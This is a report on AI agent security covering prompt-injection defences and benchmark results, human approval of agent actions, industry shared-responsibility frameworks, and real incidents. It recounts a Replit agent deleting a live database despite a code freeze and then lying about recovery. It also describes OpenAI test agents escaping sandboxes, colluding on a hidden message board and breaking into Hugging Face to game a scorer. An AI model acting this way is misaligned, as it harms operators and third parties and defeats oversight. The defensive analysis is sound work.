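AgentDojo also suits fixed plans unusually well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require this. In these tasks, outside text often contains instructions the agent needs, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. They tested defences on several models, and the results below are for GPT-4o except the last, which is for a model with its own security training.

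| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2, which filters suspicious text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Progent, which adjusts tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 55.0% | 9.0% |

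CaMeL blocked every attack in this test but failed every task. The agents were instructed never to ask for confirmation, which removed one of CaMeL's normal ways of handling a doubtful step, and the models were fairly old. Li is also the first author of DRIFT, one of the systems in the comparison. Even so, CaMeL's failure to complete any task reflects a real limit, because a program written in advance cannot be adapted to information found during the task. Li and colleagues think model training may be the more practical defence for open-ended work, but SecAlign's 9.0% attack success rate is still far too high for an agent that can move money.

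### When fixed rules are too rigid

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from NVIDIA and co-authors, argues that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their security policies. In one example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose address has changed. If its plan is fixed, it repeats the failed call, so to be useful it must be able to read the new documentation and adapt. A programming agent needs to adapt even more, because it cannot know which file to repair until it sees which test fails.

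They also show that one fixed policy can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. On AgentDojo, CaMeL allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user and the recipient may see all the information in the payment. This blocks a request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account details are in the bill. But if the user asks the agent to repay Joe for flowers from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online. A manipulated web page could then inflate the amount, and the policy would allow the payment because it doesn't require the amount to come from the user.

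Letting an agent revise its rules creates a new danger because the reason for a revision often comes from outside text. Ordinary code can check whether a web address is on an approved list, but not whether a new address makes sense for the task. Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions still need a language model, within a system that tightly limits that model's inputs and decisions.

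In the sales assistant, the café owner's email might ask for a new delivery address and a new invoice contact. The model that judges the extra change would see only a short structured record, not the email. The record would list the current task (an address change), the proposed addition (a new invoice contact) and the source of the request (a customer). The model could only allow the addition, refuse it or ask a person. An attacker would have far less opportunity to manipulate this model than one that reads whole emails.

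In another of their proposals, the agent lists the instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary software traces each one to its source. The software then blocks any that came from untrusted text or asks the user about them. They also suggest that a model could write a small program to check a particular step, such as one that accepts a revenue figure only from the correct cell of a table.

These proposals come without test results, and Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model for security decisions rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and serious ones require substantial resources. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a programming agent, whose next step depends on its last result. The wholesaler has less reason to accept it, because most emails to its sales address probably ask for one of a few things. The software firm can write fixed procedures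 for those and send the rest to staff.

Some questions have no technical answer. If a manager asks for a summary of all urgent emails, even a perfect model cannot determine which ones the manager considers urgent. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat human involvement as a core part of the design.

### Do people read what they approve?

Meta's rule and CaMeL also rely on human approval when an automatic check is not enough. That protection is weak if people approve requests without reading them, which the evidence suggests they often do.

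Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

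Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But even reviewers with a much better rate would still miss many attacks. The wholesaler in the earlier calculation expected about one successful attack a year, and a reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would reduce that to about 0.86.

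People do better in short sessions with clear descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

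In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven, but this did not help much because participants still approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Some participants may have liked the extras, since most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport.

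*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that many products' approval requests show only a bare command, which people without technical training usually cannot judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that agents often try another way after a refusal, so rejecting one command may not stop what the user objected to.

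This evidence counts more against constant approval requests than against human approval itself. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People are clearly not approving plans automatically, though plans may also deserve rejection more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones, forbidding others and making mistakes easy to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that already works similarly. Its agents read freely and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere, partly because those writes could change their own permissions.

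The wholesaler's 50,000 emails a year come to about 200 per working day. A salesperson who had to approve every action would soon do so without checking. If only changes of address needed approval, and one email in 50 requested one, there would be about four to approve a day. The software firm can also require the salesperson to phone the customer on the number already on file and enter the address the customer reads out, instead of just clicking, so that nobody can complete the step without doing the check.

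### Logs and the means to stop

When prevention fails, the wholesaler needs to know what happened. OpenAI's guide lists the minimum to record: who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. If a delivery goes to the wrong address, these records should show which email prompted the address change, what the reading model extracted and who confirmed it. The log should also keep the old address so that staff can restore it. Storing every email in full would make the log a new target for thieves, so OpenAI advises redacting sensitive content.

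The guide also distinguishes between stopping an agent and revoking its access. Another service may still hold a valid credential after the assistant's task ends, and work already under way can continue after that credential is cancelled. The wholesaler therefore needs a way to do both, which only the people who build and run the system can provide.

### A redesigned sales assistant

With these measures, the assistant would handle an email in five steps:

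1. Ordinary code checks that the email comes from the domain it claims and matches the sender to one customer record. If there is no match, or more than one, the email goes to a salesperson.
2. A reading model with no tools turns the email into a short form: the type of request, an order number and, where relevant, a new address.
3. Code selects the procedure for that type of request and obtains a credential for that customer's record, valid for five minutes.
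4. Questions about an order get a reply from a template, which goes only to the email address on file. A change of address waits for the phone call. The assistant cannot issue refunds or see credit terms.
5. The harness records each step. Any email that fits no procedure goes to a salesperson, with a draft reply from a model that has seen only that email.

The hidden instruction in the email about an oven can no longer expose another customer's order history. The reading model may obey the instruction, but it can only fill in the form, and the credential opens only the sender's own record. An instruction to copy the reply to an outside address fails because the code chooses the recipient. The assistant keeps no free-text notes between emails, so a planted document cannot affect next month's invoices. The assistant is also much less likely to confuse the two Harbour Cafés, because code identifies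 the customer by the sender's email address, not name.

Several attacks remain possible. Someone who has taken over the café owner's mailbox can ask about her orders and get a truthful answer. They can also request a new delivery address, and only the phone call prevents the change, so the attack succeeds if a salesperson skips the call and copies the address from the email. An attacker can also flood the sales inbox with messages that fit no procedure, until staff stop reading the drafts carefully. Those drafts can contain a false claim or a harmful link taken from the attacker's email.

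The assistant also does less than before. If the café owner asks the wholesaler to combine two orders and hold them until her new kitchen is ready, a salesperson has to handle the request, which the original assistant might have managed alone.

The design also relies more on the software firm's own code. A bug in the step that matches senders to customers could open the wrong record, and improving the model would not fix it.

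## How do companies and industry bodies divide the responsibility?

The redesigned sales assistant depends on the software firm's code, the wholesaler's staff and a model that neither company trained. Cloud computing split security work between companies in a similar way, and most published schemes for AI start from that division.

### The cloud precedent

A company that runs its own datacentre has to secure all of it, from the door locks to the passwords. When it rents computing power from a cloud supplier instead, the supplier secures the cloud itself and the company remains responsible for securing what it puts there. Microsoft and other suppliers publish charts, called shared responsibility models, showing which tasks move to the supplier and which stay with the customer.

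The split of responsibility between supplier and customer depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare machines and secures the operating systems and programs itself. With platform as a service, the supplier also manages the software on which the customer builds. With software as a service, the customer gets a finished application and mainly manages its own users and data.

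Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, describes a 2017 leak that exposed 198 million American voter records. Amazon's storage service worked as designed, but Deep Root Analytics, the firm that held the records, had not switched on the service's access controls. The fault was easy to assign because it lay in a setting that Deep Root was responsible for and that anyone could check afterwards.

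### One decision, several companies

Responsibility is harder to assign for the email about the oven. The model reads the hidden instruction and, because of how the provider trained it, requests another customer's order history. The software firm's harness carries out the request through a third company's connector, using access the wholesaler granted. According to the trade publication SiliconANGLE, cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers.

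A provider can train its model well, publish honest test results and still see the attack succeed, because no provider can promise that its model will resist every injection. The software firm's duty is easier to check, since investigators can establish whether the harness limited the assistant to one customer's record. After a breach, they will probably find it easier to fault a firm that left out that limit than a provider whose model failed at roughly the published rate.

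In a March 2026 submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic also emphasized what surrounds the model. It wrote that deployers often ask whether a model can be compromised but not how much damage would follow.

Investigators may also struggle to establish what happened. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an agent can act differently when given the same input twice, which makes an attack hard to replay. Customers who buy an agent as a hosted service usually cannot inspect the model or the software around it.

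### Six published divisions

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model uses the same three service types as cloud computing and divides the work into three layers. The platform layer holds the model and the machines that run it, the application layer holds the product built on top, and the usage layer covers how people use the product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A company that buys Microsoft's finished Copilot assistant therefore has fewer security duties than one that builds its own application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft advises customers to start with the finished product.

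Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (where the agent runs and the systems it can reach), but does not name an owner for each layer. The widespread reading that providers own the model and deployers own the other three layers comes from commentators such as Pik, whose company sells security products for those three. In its submission, Anthropic draws a looser division, assigning model developers the work of making models more robust and referring deployers to established practices such as sandboxing, least privilege and audit logs. A strict split by layer would also fit Anthropic poorly, since it builds the harness for Claude Code and reviews a directory of outside connectors.

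The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls agent security a shared responsibility in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The document describes five groups: model developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, third parties such as online merchants, and users. Its list of controls for deployers repeats Anthropic's submission almost word for word, so the two documents are not independent evidence of a consensus. Its wording is also permissive, since deployers "can draw on" these practices and keep audit logs "where appropriate".

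*Securing Agentic AI* assigns roles to twelve groups, including researchers, auditors and regulators. It advises each organisation to separate the controls it can enforce itself from those it must delegate and those it can only verify. For example, the wholesaler can decide which mailbox the assistant reads, but it must rely on the software firm to match senders to records and on test results to learn how well the model resists injection.

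The most detailed division is in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI wants each activity to have exactly one accountable party. The framework's charts distinguish this party, which answers for the result, from the responsible parties, which do the work.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from an existing catalogue that spreads 247 control objectives across five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestration provider, application provider and customer. For agents, the Alliance adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability.

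The table compares the other five on each duty. It uses "designer" for the software firm's role and "deployer" for the wholesaler's, whatever each body calls them. Anthropic and the Forum do not consistently separate the two roles, and Microsoft's "customer" can mean either.

| Duty | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic | Microsoft | CoSAI | *Securing Agentic AI* | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
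| Make the model resist injection | Model provider | Model provider | Microsoft filters inputs to its hosted services | Model provider | Model provider | Largely agreed |
| Limit access to data and tools | Designer or deployer | Designer or deployer | Customer | Designer builds the limits, deployer decides which data | Designer | Shared |
| Isolate the code the agent runs | Designer or deployer | Designer or deployer | Not assigned separately | Agent platform and cloud provider | Infrastructure provider and designer | Shared |
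| Check outside tools | Not assigned, though some model providers vet them | Directory operators, with users testing the rest | Whoever builds the application | Designer | Model provider, among others | Disputed |
| Monitor the agent and keep logs | Designer or deployer | Designer or deployer | Customer, for usage | Deployer monitors, platform supplies log controls | Designer and deployer | Shared |
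| Let people intervene | Not assigned | Anthropic, in its own products | Customer | Designer builds the means, deployer sets the policy | Deployer requires it by contract | Shared |
| Answer for harm within the agent's permissions | Not assigned | Not assigned | Customer keeps its agents lawful | Depends on the agent's autonomy | Unclear | No agreed owner |

### Where duties overlap

Sharing a duty works when each company has a distinct part of it, as in CoSAI's treatment of access. The wholesaler decides that the assistant may see orders but not credit terms, and the software firm writes the check that enforces this decision. The firm is at fault if the check is missing, and the wholesaler is at fault if it never classified credit terms as confidential.

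CoSAI works through the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider has to keep the damage from spreading through its infrastructure. The application's developer is accountable for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation running the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data and responding to the incident. CoSAI aims to replace arguments over fault with a list of failed controls, each with an owner who must repair it.

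This would help the wholesaler get its assistant fixed, but it is less useful for deciding how much each company contributed to the harm. All four controls may have failed, and any one of them might have prevented the harm.

CoSAI also makes an exception to its rule of one accountable party for the most independent agents. It uses a six-level scale of autonomy adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or supervises, the application's developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review the results later, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform.

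On this scale, a customer can shift accountability to the software firm by relaxing its own supervision. Suppose a wholesaler's salesperson requests each draft from the assistant and sends it herself. The wholesaler is accountable for the reply. If the wholesaler then lets the assistant send replies within set limits, the assistant moves to level 3 and the software firm becomes accountable. This makes sense if the firm designed and sold the automatic mode, because its guardrails now replace the salesperson's checks. It makes much less sense if the firm advised against the change. CoSAI reduces the problem by keeping the organisation accountable for the limits it sets on autonomous operation, but the most likely dispute is then whether the limits or the guardrails were at fault.

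Having an Agent Owner, as the Cloud Security Alliance proposes, would avoid some of this. If the wholesaler were the owner, the café owner could take any complaint to it without first finding out which company's software had failed. Some organisations already do something similar internally. *Securing Agentic AI* lists naming a human "owner of record" for each agent among the practices its survey found helpful. But the wholesaler would then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect and a harness it did not write, and would need a way to recover its losses from the companies that made them.

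### Duties without an owner

These schemes give toolmakers few duties. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as companies that supply tools and harnesses for others to integrate, and its summary of roles lists no security task for them. CoSAI's chart makes the application's developer accountable for plugins and data connections, and has no column for the companies that make them. Yet the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change how the tool behaves after the customer has approved it. Anthropic warned NIST that a tool that was harmless at approval could later start returning manipulated results or copying out conversations, and that the agent would have no way to tell. A dispute over MCP servers has already tested how far the protocol's creator is responsible for what others build with it.

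Anthropic's main defence is curation, which means it reviews tools before listing them in its directory. It advises customers to try any other tool in a sandbox before connecting it to real data. To follow that advice, the wholesaler would have to test an email connector that it lacks the staff and source code to examine. The software firm is better placed to test it, but only the connector's maker knows when an update is coming.

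Harm by an agent that stays within its permissions has no agreed owner either. Anthropic gives three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes every email that fits either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
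- An agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

In all of these cases, no attacker broke in, no user misused the product, and the agent did nothing that its access controls forbade. NIST's incident guidance concerns events that occur "without lawful authority", and all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), which summarises more than 80 submissions to NIST, reports that Microsoft also told the agency that existing incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A security team that follows the current definitions might not open a case, leaving the wholesaler's sales team to deal with the deleted emails.

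Responsibility for such harm depends on what the user could reasonably expect. In the first example, the model misread an ambiguous sentence, but a harness that required confirmation before bulk deletions would have caught the error, and a more careful user might have too. Anthropic asked NIST for shared terms to describe these failures but did not propose who should be responsible for them. *Securing Agentic AI* acknowledges that it remains unclear how developers, deployers and vendors share responsibility for failures.

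These divisions of responsibility do the least for people outside the chain. The Forum's "third parties" are businesses such as merchants and website hosts, which may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. *Securing Agentic AI* lists twelve groups, including think tanks and standards bodies, but none for people in the café owner's position. The table reasonably gives her no duties, but it also doesn't specifically require any company to tell her that the assistant sent her order history to a stranger.

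No company takes responsibility for the security of the whole system, either. *Securing Agentic AI* states that no single party can guarantee it, because the model, the tools for building agents and the permissions often come from different companies. The software firm comes closest, since it chose how to combine the parts. But it does not control the model provider's updates, and it may never see how the wholesaler's staff use the approval screen.

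### Who pays when an agent goes wrong?

In CoSAI's sense, being accountable means being responsible for a control and for repairing it. Who pays for the damage is a separate matter that depends on the law and the contracts between the companies. Microsoft, for example, tells customers who build agents with its Foundry tools that they are responsible for complying with all laws and safety standards that apply to those agents. This applies even when a customer builds an agent from Microsoft's sample code, but it does not by itself determine who bears a particular loss.

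Three kinds of contract term usually matter most for dividing responsibility. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. A liability cap limits what the supplier must pay if it breaks its promises. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses or claims, often claims from outsiders.

Suppose the leaked order history costs the wholesaler $20,000 in lost business and legal fees, and the software firm admits its permission check was faulty. If the contract caps the firm's liability at a year's fees of $6,000, the wholesaler bears the other $14,000. The firm might try to recover its $6,000 from the model provider by arguing that a better model would have ignored the hidden instruction. It will get nothing if the provider's terms exclude liability for losses caused by the model's outputs. An indemnity against copyright claims would not help either company, because nobody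 claims the assistant copied anything.

The deployer is also the company that a harmed customer can identify. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a passenger $812.02 because its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. The passenger did not need to know who supplied the chatbot. Whether an airline in that position can recover the cost from its suppliers depends on the terms it negotiated when it bought the software.

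*Securing Agentic AI* therefore advises buyers to require audit trails, human oversight and clear liability structures in their procurement contracts. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI likewise tells organisations to require clauses that hold the agent platform's provider accountable for outcomes. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a restaurant wholesaler will more often have to accept the standard contract, as will the software firm when it signs up with a model provider.

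Voluntary guidance could still affect who pays. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, expect that courts would use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that insurers and government buyers would adopt it too. A company that followed the standard would then have a defence, while one that ignored it would have to explain why.

That gives companies a reason to influence it. The most common request in the submissions was for NIST to extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several companies and industry groups, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, argued that an agent needs at least one fixed enforcement layer outside the model. This fits the technical evidence, but it also places the decisive control in a layer where many of the commenters sell products. The App Association,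 which represents small developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut its members out. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company can dominate the process now, because the companies involved work at so many different layers.

Anthropic told NIST that the harness and the environment determine the consequences of a failure. It also said that product-level controls are hard to standardise, and that NIST should have a clear theory of their benefit before setting standards for them. Caution is reasonable because a coding agent and a sales assistant need different controls, but this approach would lead to common tests for the model and much less standardisation for the layers that Anthropic considers more important. Anthropic did ask NIST to describe secure defaults for toolmakers and how operators of tool directories should vet the tools they list.

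### What builders did in practice

A published division of responsibility helps only if the companies building agents know about it and act on it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research attacked with permission in 2025. One was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs software faults, and the other was a platform on which customers design and publish their own agents. Weaknesses in both let the testers run their own commands on the computers hosting the agents and reach data they should not have been able to access.

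The testers then asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The team behind the repair assistant said that a user who asked the assistant to look at a fault report had consented to everything it did next. But an attacker could hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read and the user could not see, so the user would have approved the request without knowing what was in it.

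The same team had assumed its cloud environment was secure enough because it had safely hosted ordinary applications. The team monitored for suspicious activity from outside, so the agent's commands, which came from a trusted internal service, raised no alarm. The cloud supplier could have met every duty in its own chart without closing this gap, because it came from what the team had chosen to run there.

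The agent-building platform had few restrictions because its makers expected customers to add safeguards before deploying their agents. A customer could just as reasonably have expected a commercial platform to isolate the code it ran. CoSAI assigns sandboxing to the agent platform's provider, but it published that division of responsibility only after the tests.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers often leave security to vague instructions in the model's prompt, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risk. The tests covered only two products, which is too few to establish how common this is, and both may have changed since 2025. But it happened even at companies with formal security reviews.

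They propose reducing the expertise developers need by having researchers supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that developers can add with a simple call from their code. For the software firm in the example, this would be more useful than another list of duties. Somebody would still have to maintain the sandbox, and the firm would still have to decide what the assistant may do outside it.

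## What do real incidents show about who could have prevented the harm?

The teams that Eykholt and colleagues tested faced attackers who had permission and did no damage. Other companies learned about their gaps from real incidents. In 2025 and 2026, a coding agent deleted a customer's database, security researchers and Anthropic disagreed about a weakness in MCP, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip about a murder. The same questions apply to each case: who built the model and the system around it, who set the permissions, who suffered the harm, who noticed it, who accepted responsibility, and what changed.

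### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where customers describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 12 days building a product there in July 2025, NDTV reported. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, adds that the agent then fabricated data that covered up the error. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and Lemkin gave eleven instructions to leave the live system alone.

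Those instructions were text in the model's context, like the sales assistant's system prompt. They made a deletion less likely but could not rule it out, because Replit's software gave the agent access to the live data during development. Software teams normally avoid this by working on a test copy, a long-standing precaution. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin recalled that the first rule his technical chief taught him was never to touch the production database.

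The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every earlier version was gone. He tried the function and it worked. The OECD entry describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin's account is firsthand, and Fortune (2025) also reported that he recovered the data. A successful rollback can still lose work, because it also reverses the customer's own later edits, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack.

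Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, accepted responsibility within days. He wrote that the Replit agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing anything.

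All of these remedies changed the platform, and none required a different model. Lemkin could have kept a separate backup, but that is a lot to expect of customers when the service's appeal is that the agent does the engineering.

Separate databases would not prevent the false statement about the rollback. A customer who has just lost data shouldn't have to ask the agent that deleted it whether a backup exists. Masad said that customers could already restore a backup with one click. The platform needed to show Lemkin that option when he lost his data, without going through the model.

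### A weakness in MCP, or in the products that use it

Replit could repair its platform alone, but nobody has that kind of control over Anthropic's MCP, which many other companies build into their products. An agent often reaches a tool through a small program called an MCP server. When the server is on the same computer as the agent, the agent's software starts it by running a command from a settings file and then exchanges messages with it. This method is called STDIO, short for standard input and output.

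In April 2026 the company OX Security argued that the method was unsafe by design, because the software runs whatever command the settings contain. Anyone who can alter the settings can run their own program on the machine. *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (TechTalks, 2026) describes how a malicious web page could lead an AI coding assistant to change its own settings. In one such assistant, Windsurf, the new command ran without the programmer's approval.

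OX's work led to more than ten published vulnerabilities rated high or critical, in products such as LiteLLM, LangFlow and Windsurf. OX also estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, more than 7,000 of them open to the public internet, and counted 150 million downloads of the affected packages. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats these totals as unverified estimates, because automated systems inflate download counts, but accepts that the number of exposed systems is not small.

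OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem at the source. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists its four requests:

- Settings should refer to a declared description of the server, not contain a free-form command.
- The software should block high-risk commands unless they are on an approved list.
- Developers should have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands with parts that can vary.
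- Marketplaces for MCP servers should require security descriptions signed by developers with a verified identity.

By that account, Anthropic declined all four and updated a document. Many reports add that Anthropic called the method a secure default and said that developers were responsible for checking what goes into the settings. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes that explanation to OX and notes that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected. OX calls Anthropic's position "Fault-Diversion", meaning that it pushes a hard security task onto thousands of downstream developers.

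ARMO, another security company, offered a reasonable defence of Anthropic's position. The method is meant to start local programs. Installing an ordinary software package also runs a stranger's code, and nobody calls that a flaw in the installer. On this view, developers should vet MCP servers as they vet any other software they depend on, and the fault lies with a product that lets outsiders write to its settings. This argument is convincing when a programmer types the settings by hand, but less so for Windsurf, which could rewrite its own settings after reading a web page, something an ordinary installer does not do.

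The case for a change at the source rests mostly on how many systems it would protect. If OX's figure of 200,000 is right and 95% of those responsible check their settings properly, 10,000 systems would still be exposed. A safer default in the shared software could protect many of them without any action by their owners, though some legitimate servers would stop working until a developer permitted them. The "dangerous mode" seems the easiest of the four requests to meet, but it would help only if the switch were somewhere an attacker could not reach. An attacker who can edit the settings file could also change a switch stored there.

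The makers of several affected products later fixed their own use of MCP, but others did not. PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE* reports that the official development kits still behaved the same way, though PolicyLayer is a vendor with an interest in selling protection.

This dispute is about what attackers could do and involves no known victim, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the Replit case. It still shows a problem with holding the system designer responsible for everything. Windsurf's maker is responsible for choosing to let its assistant edit the settings without approval, but it was building on a default that Anthropic had chosen for everyone. Anthropic's responsibility here comes from writing the standard, not from Claude or its training, and the published divisions of responsibility hardly cover that role.

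### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, using GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some of its credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in updates to its first public notice that the agents also got into four accounts on other services.

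The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

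Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they gained nothing from the intrusion.

#### The missing safeguards

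OpenAI had switched off some protections on purpose. A filter that makes a model refuse to hack would spoil a test of how well it can hack. But other safeguards from its commercial products were missing too, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the results of trying them afterwards:

| Safeguard missing from the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|
| The harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT | The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
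| Automatic review of the agent's actions | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff does not reduce the agent's skills, so the need to measure a model's full ability does not explain the last gap. OpenAI now requires such a monitor for tests of this kind.

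The 100-fold figure is close to experimental evidence on whether the model or the system matters more, since the same models behaved very differently in a different harness. It should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI built the evaluation after the incident, reported the largest improvement, and has good reason to reassure its customers. Training also played a part. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding system had become more common during a training run that fed into the internal model, and that training had rewarded some of them. OpenAI created this tendency as the model provider and, as the system designer, left out the safeguards that would probably have contained it.

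#### Detection and notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop before anyone outside was affected. Its two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advise that it need not stop |
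| 5 July | Staff find that an internal service has an intruder with administrator rights, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents |
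| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

The decision to resume on 7 July looks the worst in hindsight. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Another team in the company had seen some of those messages six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Supervision and internal communication failed, and these are usually the deployer's responsibility. A better model would not have got the right people to talk to each other.

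Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the attack. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. The victim therefore had to work around model-level safeguards during an attack by models running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face was careful not to present this as an argument against safety filters, but it does show their limits, since a filter that checks only the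 text often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker.

Hugging Face could have prevented some of the harm too. The agents used two flaws in how it processed datasets, which it has since fixed, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. Preventing those gaps was a matter of ordinary security duties, which do not make Hugging Face responsible for somebody else's experiment.

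#### Responsibility and remedies

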